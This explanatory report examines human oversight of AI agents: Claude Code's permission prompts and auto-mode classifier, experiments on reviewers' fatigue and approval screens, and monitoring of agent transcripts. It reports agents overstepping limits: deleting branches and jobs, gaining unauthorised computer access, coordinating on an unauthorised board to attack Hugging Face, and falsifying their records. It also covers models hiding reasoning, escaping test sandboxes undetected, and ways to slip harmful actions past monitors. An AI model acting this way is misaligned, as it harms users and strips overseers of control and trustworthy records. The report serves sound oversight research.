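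An organisation that wants to know whether its reviewers are overseeing an aid should therefore measure *c* directly. Raees and Papangelis point out that agreement rates don't show whether people agreed with right or wrong advice, so they can't replace *c*. On this measure, the hotel-review readers who saw labels and shaded highlights corrected only about a quarter of the program's errors. People who saw two suggested answers were right on a quarter of the questions the model got wrong, hardly more than people without help. The law students corrected most of their assistant's errors, which is better evidence of oversight than their higher accuracy.

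Measuring *c* gets harder as aids improve. If an aid is right 99% of the time, reviewers have to judge about 5,000 items to encounter 50 of its errors. Planting errors, like the fictional weapons in airport X-rays, would make the measurement much faster, provided that someone removes them before they affect a real decision.

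## Coding agents: approving each command or letting a classifier decide

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software by editing files and running commands on a developer's computer. A wrong command can delete files, publish a password or take down a live service. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the developer for permission before it changed a file or ran a command. Its permission prompt shows the proposed action but highlights nothing and gives no verdict, so the developer judges the action unaided.

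In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, decides whether an action may go ahead. Auto mode became the default on several subscriptions in August, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every subscription. The classifier's binding verdict has therefore replaced the decision of an unaided person, much as when software closes security alerts automatically.

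### What auto mode blocks and when it asks

Many actions skip the classifier, including reading files and editing those in the project folder, where the developer can review the changes later. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. By default, it blocks the agent from running code straight from the internet, sending sensitive data to outsiders, deploying to a live service, mass-deleting data in cloud storage, and "force-pushing", which overwrites a project's shared history. It also blocks whatever the developer has ruled out in the conversation, for example by writing "don't push".

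When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. The user sees a notification and can approve the action anyway. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

Under this arrangement, a wrong block usually means only that the agent has to try once more. Auto mode can therefore block on much weaker evidence than Google's build checks, which hold up a developer when they are wrong.

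### The classifier's errors

The classifier works in two passes. The first quickly flags anything that might be dangerous, and the second reasons about the flagged actions before deciding. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, gives error rates for both:

| | First pass only | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
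| Dangerous actions missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 synthetic actions) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. The first pass alone would catch about nine of them and block about 850 harmless actions. With both passes, the classifier would catch about eight and block about 40 harmless actions. The second pass therefore prevents around 800 wrong blocks but lets through roughly one more dangerous action. Only about one in six of the remaining blocks would be correct, which is tolerable because the agent can try again.

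The 52 dangerous actions came from real sessions in which Claude had gone further than an Anthropic employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly counted it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to a force-push. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested an early version of the classifier on deliberately ambiguous requests like this one and found a miss rate of 81%.

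Anthropic doesn't show the classifier the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. It also withholds the files and web pages the agent has read, because these may contain an attacker's instructions. The classifier did worse in tests when its input included this material. Liu and Gao's code-auditing models were similarly susceptible to false assurances.

The text of a command doesn't always reveal what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out temporary files and rebuilds a program. In one project the command does only that, but in another a configuration file makes it delete the source code.

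Wu and colleagues built an automatic approver that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project. An AI model then judges a report of what happened, such as which files changed and whether the command tried to contact another computer. They tested it on tasks where an ordinary-looking command ran a tool with hidden harmful behaviour. Harm occurred in 7.8% of these tasks with the new approver, compared with at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems, including auto mode running on the same model. The new approver blocked only 1.0% of harmless versions of the same tasks. No people took part, but a person reading the command would have the same difficulty as an AI model that sees only the text.

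### One dangerous command among many

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove that they are careless, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. A test of whether users notice dangerous commands has to include some.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew this was an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also ran the classifier on the same commands.

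| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

(Anthropic published the totals for each side and the figures of 800 and 6. The rest follow by subtraction.)

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier stopped 89.0% (937 commands). Letting either one stop a command would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%.

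The testers caught 5% of the commands that the classifier missed and 15% of those it blocked. If their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of 6. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too. An unaided reviewer would therefore have been a poor backup for this classifier, and might do even worse after learning that it had passed a command, as people did after an all-clear on a mammogram.

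The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. This is more direct evidence of fatigue than Layman and Roden's experiment on security alerts. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, though, because testers who approve quickly get through more prompts and so may make up a larger share of those who saw the dangerous command late.

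This experiment compared an unaided person with an automatic verdict, so it doesn't show whether highlighting works better than a verdict. No group saw the risky part of a command highlighted, a description of its effects or a warning from the classifier. If the classifier had only warned people about the 937 commands, the number stopped could have ranged from about 143 (if everyone ignored the warnings) to 943 (if everyone followed them).

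The testers also had little reason to worry about the code because it wasn't theirs. Developers working on their own projects have more to lose and know better what a command might destroy. Anthropic, which commissioned the test, sells the product and benefits if users accept fewer interruptions. The company did not report how often the testers or the classifier stopped harmless commands in this experiment, and a reviewer who rejected every command would have scored 100%. The large gap makes it hard to believe that routine clicking protects anyone, but the 13.6% figure doesn't reliably estimate how well a careful developer would do.

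In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks through instructions hidden in web pages or files.

Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Anthropic had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These data are weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. The safety systems may also have flagged the two kinds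 of session for different reasons.

### Whether fewer prompts bring better review

If people tire of prompts, a tool could prompt them only about the most suspicious actions. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this with 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately hard to judge. The tool gives each action a risk score, runs those below a threshold automatically, and sends the rest to a reviewer. Lowering the threshold lets fewer dangerous actions run unseen, but it also tires the reviewer.

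The model assumes that the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to some capacity *C*, then gets steadily worse. After *n* reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th review, half of the dangerous actions by the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onwards. The safest policy is then to leave about a third of the actions unreviewed:

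| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to review | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time if the tool sent most routine actions to the reviewer. If it sent only about a quarter of them, the attack didn't work until there were about 100 harmless actions.

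Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the assumed fatigue curve, which isn't based on measurements of real people. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect and never recovers from fatigue. Turan alone labeled the actions and classed two-thirds of them as dangerous, a far larger share than in ordinary work. The model shows that extra review can make a system less safe under these conditions, but it doesn't establish how many prompts are too many.

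Anthropic's experiment suggests that the starting point is far too optimistic. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 commands, ten of them dangerous. A developer who has to approve every command, and mostly catches dangerous ones at the late-session rate of 5%, will stop an average of about 0.5 dangerous commands. If a tool flags the 40 most suspicious commands, including nine of the dangerous ones, a fresh developer who catches 17% will stop one or two, about three times as many. But blocking all 40 automatically would stop nine. Selective prompts would need to make people examine each command much more closely to stop a similar number.

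Showing people fewer approval prompts doesn't guarantee that they will examine each one more closely. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked to approve each action, another had an AI model decide, and the third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

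The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11, but the people who set them blocked 20 percentage points less of the assistant's overreach than people who were asked to approve each action, and 15 points less than the AI model. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then usually approved the action when the prompt came. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Setting the rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

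Yan's figures also imply that people who approved every action blocked slightly more overreach than the AI model did, which is the opposite of Anthropic's result. But more than a third of the actions were overreach, and there were only 18 prompts. As in X-ray screening, people are probably much better at catching problems that occur often.

### Why people question plans but not commands

Claude Code can write a plan and ask the user to approve it before it starts work. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. Some of that difference arises because rejecting a command usually stops it, whereas rejecting a plan lets the user ask for changes. Many of the rejected plans were probably safe but not what the user wanted, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people detect danger.

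Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 survey of permission designs, found that plans and previews of file changes give people the most information, and the usual one-line command gives the least. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and attributed 31 of them partly to prompts that showed a command without its effects. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run "setup.py" lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

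Developers also have more to gain from correcting a plan. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers worked hard on plans because changing a design is easier than repairing finished code. They discussed alternatives with the agent, divided the work into small tasks and sometimes wrote the crucial lines themselves. They rarely watched the agent work, and when they did, they mostly skimmed its record.

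This means a harmful step can go unnoticed even when the plan is sensible. Several of the developers treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. But in one incident at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (old copies of a project's code), and it tried to delete the shared copies, though the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Approving a plan to clean up wouldn't have settled which copies to delete.

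The contrast between plans and commands has a parallel in how developers review code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, so general carelessness can't explain these approvals.

Greater awareness of the risks does not seem to make developers review actions more closely. Developers who had heard of incidents had 2.8 times the odds of approving actions without close review, even after adjustment for how much they used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving most types of action without close review more often than others did. These are self-reports, and people who approve more may have more occasion to hear about incidents. Still, the findings give little reason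 to expect that another warning would make people read prompts.

Reviewers may also pay less attention to code over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed code changes by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points for GitHub's Copilot and 3.8 points for another agent, Devin. Reviewers may have become less attentive, but the agents may also have improved, or reviewers may have learned which changes were safe.

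### Prompts that show the consequences

A permission prompt can omit the one fact a reviewer needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. When the agent later asks to send the file, the recipient is correct and the filename looks ordinary. A reviewer can spot the problem only by connecting the request to something that happened several steps earlier.

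Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens with 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Every volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent doing office work, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
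| Details, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen showed evidence in a sentence such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", with the relevant log entries highlighted. It gave no verdict on whether this broke the user's instructions. People using this screen approved fewer than half as many forbidden actions as people who saw only a short description.

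Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence reduced wrong approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. With either screen, people approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of steps.

The volunteers worked under much better conditions than a developer does, with only 12 requests to judge, half of them bad. Even with the short description, they stopped 45% of forbidden actions, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The best screen took 17 seconds longer per decision than the short description, which adds almost an hour over 200 commands. A developer would therefore have time for this kind of review only on a small number of important actions.

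The software that traces where a file's contents came from can also give a verdict. In a separate test without people, it detected 89% of violations. When it could block actions, one agent did harm in 5.0% of cases, down from 43.3%, with a small loss of legitimate work. People and software faced different cases, so these figures don't show which would do better on the same ones. The display has the same limitation as the verdict, because the software can't warn a reviewer about a consequence it hasn't detected.

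### Protecting the reviewer's attention

Better screens may not be enough if overseeing agents makes people worse at it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that it does, because reviewers lose practice at the underlying task, stop following what the system is doing and get used to approving. If developers then train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve without scrutiny.

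Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both the software and the job. An agent could complete a meaningful piece of work and present all the changes together instead of asking about each command. Reviewers could record their own judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks and plant known errors to detect when reviewers stop paying attention. They could also assign approval decisions to someone who doesn't benefit from saying yes. Claude Code users do have an incentive to approve commands, since they are usually waiting for the task to finish.

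Mitchell and colleagues agree that clearer explanations and better logs would help, but argue that no interface can make up for long sessions, missing expertise or targets that reward speed. Their paper brings together research from other fields and doesn't test the proposals on people supervising coding agents. Extra steps could backfire if users can switch them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already start in a mode that skips nearly all permission prompts. Of the 290 incident reports, 80 involved users who had let the agent act without approval.

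A mixed design would use a classifier to choose which actions a person sees. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a prototype of this kind, built by an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company. A small AI model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. The engineer abandoned the prototype when auto mode became available, and Anthropic reports no figures on what the reviewers caught or missed.

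Claude Code users can set up something similar by writing rules that require their approval for particular commands, such as publishing code, while the classifier decides the rest. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A developer who gets three approval requests a day can spend several minutes on each, enough time to open the script and check what it would change.

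## Reading the records of AI agents: suspicion scores and flagged passages

An agent's record, or transcript, contains its instructions, the reasoning it wrote down, its commands and their results. Reading it afterwards can't stop a harmful command, but the reviewer sees the whole sequence of steps and nobody is waiting for an answer. However, the records can be too long for a person to read in full. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 records of OpenAI agents, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of a word). Even if each record were only one million tokens long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read them all.

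AI companies produce far more than that. In November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote to the prime minister about how these companies use their own agents. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German summary of AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), about 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated system flags about 100,000 of their records, and people read about 50 of those, or one in 2,000.

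### Choosing records and choosing passages

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement, in which a separate AI model, the monitor, reads the records and flags suspicious activity. Human reviewers then judge whether the flagged activity is concerning and decide what to do. The monitor typically assigns a suspicion score or a severity category. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that a detection can trigger an automatic safeguard instead of a human review.

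Other tools help a person search the records. Docent, made by the research organisation Transluce, lets the user describe a behaviour in ordinary words, such as "the agent cheats on the test". A language model then searches many records for it, quotes matching passages and groups similar ones. The user reads the passages and decides what they mean.

Reviewers can use a suspicion score to decide which record to open, and quoted passages to find where in the record to look. Without the passages, a reviewer who opens a million-token record with a score of 9 out of 10 has 50 hours of reading to do. When there are too many records to read, something has to select which ones people read, and the rest pass without review. Within a selected record, the tool can still highlight passages without judging them.

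### How a threshold becomes a verdict

Suppose a company's agents produce 100,000 records a week, 20 of which show something harmful. A monitor scores each record from 1 to 10, and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each record they receive.

| Lowest score sent to a person | Good records sent | Bad records sent | Reading time | Bad records nobody reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,000 | 18 | 836 hours | 2 |
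| 7 | 500 | 14 | 86 hours | 6 |
| 9 | 40 | 8 | 8 hours | 12 |

If the company has one reviewer for one day a week, the threshold has to be 9. Records that score 8 and records that score 1 then both effectively pass. The monitor gave six harmful records a moderately suspicious score of 7 or 8, but no reviewer will see them.

The company sets this threshold by how much reviewers have time to read, not by how much harm a missed record could do. If it doubles the number of agents without hiring more reviewers, it has to raise the threshold again, even though a record with a score of 9 is as suspicious as before.

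A second model can help the reviewer find more bad records in the same eight hours. Suppose it rereads the 514 records with scores of 7 or more and sends the reviewer 12 of the 14 bad ones and 36 of the 500 good ones. The reviewer still gets 48 records, but 12 of them are bad instead of eight. The drawback is that the second model closes the other 466 suspicious records without human review, just as software closes security alerts.

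The reviewer could also read some records from below the threshold. With a threshold of 9, about one in 78 of the records scored 7 or 8 is bad, compared with one in 8,300 of all unsent records. But a reviewer who read ten of the 7s and 8s each week would find a bad record only about one week in eight. Such a sample is mainly useful for checking, over several months, whether the threshold is in the right place.

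### OpenAI's critic experiment

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on people working with an AI critic. OpenAI trains its models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, but raters overlook mistakes. To help them, the researchers trained a model to comment on particular places in a piece of code and explain what was wrong there.

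People preferred the critic's comments to human-written ones in 63% of cases where the code contained mistakes an AI had made in ordinary use. The critic also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. It found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless", although most of those tasks did not involve code and the critic had not been trained for them.

The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer false ones, so they contributed mainly by removing false alarms. In Tufano and colleagues' later experiment, developers who started from GPT-4's review also did not noticeably extend the list of real bugs.

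The result is encouraging because companies need the people who review flagged records to remove false alarms. But the contractors could check a comment by reading the lines of code it referred to, whereas a reviewer checking a claim that an agent deceived its user on step 400 may have to understand the previous 399 steps. The experiment also doesn't compare pointing to code with judging it, because every comment did both.

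### Monitors tested without people

Much of the newer evidence comes from tests of the monitor alone. In one test described in AISI's letter, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra monitored another model and missed 19% of known rule violations. When Astra could also read the other model's written reasoning, it missed 51%, according to ai-monitor.

Extra information should not make an ideal judge worse, but a monitor may accept the justifications in an agent's reasoning, so Anthropic hides them from Claude Code's classifier. The test had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show whether the reasoning would mislead people in the same way. A miss rate is also hard to interpret without a false alarm rate.

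According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a staff member of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's monitoring. They found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. This too tested the software and not the people who read its output.

### What the companies count

Companies' own accounts describe monitoring in daily use. They contain counts of what happened, not comparisons between reviewers with different aids.

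| | Material | Flagged by AI | Passed to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, internal coding agents, five months | Tens of millions of records | About 1,000 at moderate severity, none at the highest | About 1,000 |
| Anthropic, internal agents | Records from about 30,000 agents at a time | About 100,000 | About 50 |
| Anthropic, contractors' chats, eleven months | About 133 million exchanges | 1,197 | 62, plus a sample of 30 |

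OpenAI's monitor flagged fewer than one record in 10,000, or about seven a day, few enough for people to examine each one. Many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. Those tests resemble the fictional weapons in airport X-rays, but because of them the 1,000 alerts aren't a count of real misbehaviour.

To check for misses, OpenAI compared the alerts with incidents that employees had reported through other channels. The monitor had flagged all of them, as well as others. This is reassuring, but the incidents employees notice are probably easier to detect than the rest. The number of reports matters too. If there were 20, a monitor that misses 14% of such incidents would have a one in 20 chance of catching them all.

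Anthropic's figures show a much steeper reduction. ai.rud.is reports that about 50 records a week reach human reviewers after a second stage filters out false positives. The 100,000 flagged records probably also cover a week, though ai-monitor doesn't give the period. The second stage therefore makes the final decision on nearly every flagged record. If one in 1,000 of the records it closes were harmful, it would close about 100 harmful records for every 50 records that people read.

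A fault had switched off Anthropic's filters for dangerous biology in the contractors' chats, so the company later searched the chats for misuse. These are conversations with people rather than agents' records, but the search shows each step in narrowing down transcripts for staff to read. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a model flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

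Knowing who had written each chat removed 95% of the flags, and a better reading of the text could not easily have removed as many. Security analysts dismiss benign triggers in the same way. Reading the flagged chats can't show how many harmful ones the model failed to flag.

### Records that no monitor reads

Anthropic's monitors also skip part of the traffic. In August 2026, they covered all the written reasoning from common types of agent software, 25% of the more consequential actions by common coding agents, and 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model used tools. At 0.2% coverage, a monitor that flagged every harmful request it checked would still catch only one in 500.

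One agent ran entirely outside this system. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave it an open-ended task on a sensitive computer cluster. It started another agent, which deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic discovered the agents because of the deletion. The company believes the agent that deleted the jobs meant to delete only its own, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

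Monitoring of tests on new models was another gap. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company generally reviewed only a sample of the records from these tests, and only after the tests had finished. In July, the company found that models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during such tests. It did not start looking until two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office.

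Anthropic later searched 481 million records and flagged 9.2 million for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A person taking ten minutes over each flagged record would have needed about 770 working years, so Anthropic used its own models for this review as well. One incident from January came to light only in August.

Anthropic has since added a classifier that monitors agents in real time during tests. If an agent tries to break out of its test environment, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The person can then investigate without rushing, because the verdict has already taken effect.

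### When reviewers dismiss correct flags

A flag helps only if the reviewer acts on it. Anthropic's automated monitors also examine the training environments in which its models practise tasks, and flag those that a model can pass by cheating. Reviewers then decide whether each flag is correct. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

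The low-prevalence effect is unlikely to explain the dismissals, because real flaws were not rare. When Anthropic stopped all changes to its environments for about a month in April 2026 and checked them, it flagged more than 10% for problems and reinstated those only after they were fixed. Workload is a better explanation, since Anthropic was producing environments faster than its staff could vet them. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, which puts the burden of proof on the reviewer who wants to close a case. Anthropic gives no figures for how often reviewers were wrong, and its report describes the company's experience rather than an experiment.

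Judging agents' records is probably harder than judging environments. In the deception questions described earlier, people did poorly on the transcripts of office agents. Human review may add little if a monitor passes on a suspicious record without indicating what is suspicious about it.

### Searching the records of 1,200 agents

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues is an example of people relying on flagged passages at a large scale. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI finding out what the agents had done and why.

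The investigators searched for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents with no benefit to the agent's own task. For each search, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol went through all the records and listed the most relevant entries. It explained what was happening in each one, rated its importance from 1 to 5 and gave a reason for the rating. An AI agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, followed up on some of them, and wrote a report. The investigators read these reports and looked at selected passages themselves.

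The design began as highlighting, but the AI ended up doing much of the judging. The AI agents wrote well over 1,000 pages of analysis, which often failed to emphasise the most important findings. Short quotations were hard to interpret without a lot of context. For three of the twelve searches, the investigators had little time to read or use the latest analysis. They write that they had to defer to the AI agents "to a substantial extent".

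They did check thoroughly whether they had the right records. They drew 100 messages at random from the message board and had an AI agent look for the sender of each. It found the exact action that had sent the message in 93 cases and a likely sender in six more. On an earlier visit, a similar test had suggested that their 285 or so records covered only a minority of the activity, and OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 records, some of which they already had. A test like this takes little effort and detects gaps that reading the records carefully could not reveal.

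It doesn't show whether the searches found what was in the records. An early search for deception missed that agents had falsified some entries in their own records. The investigators found examples during follow-up work and added a search for tampering, which led them to at least 96 affected records. All the falsified entries they found were small tests. A search tool can detect most cases of the behaviour a person describes and still miss a related behaviour that nobody described.

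The choice of passages can also be biased. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, so its selection may have made the agents look better than they were. Copies of the same model had also taken part in the incident, and although the investigators noticed no case of the model misleading them, they could not rule it out. Checking that a quotation is typical of the record takes much more reading than checking that it appears there.

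They think that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the AI agents' errors. But no one would have had enough time, and the investigation would not have been feasible without AI. The investigation had no comparison group, so it can't show whether scores alone would have led to worse conclusions.

### What the record does not contain

Both designs depend on the agent's record. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

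One of these properties is that models write down their reasoning when a problem is hard. The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when a researcher tells them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models do it in ordinary use.

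AISI also told models to break out of simulated test environments while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. None of these tests included human reviewers.

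If an agent's reason for an action is not in its record, a highlighting aid has no passage to quote and a verdict aid has no basis for a higher score. Either way, the record looks clean to the reviewer. The reviewer can still read the record and ask whether the actions make sense without the missing reasoning, but only if something leads them to open it.

Evidence from outside the record can do that. For example, the deleted jobs on Anthropic's cluster were visible even though no monitor had read the agent's record. Anthropic has since expanded activity logging on its computers so that staff can notice unexpected behaviour as it happens.
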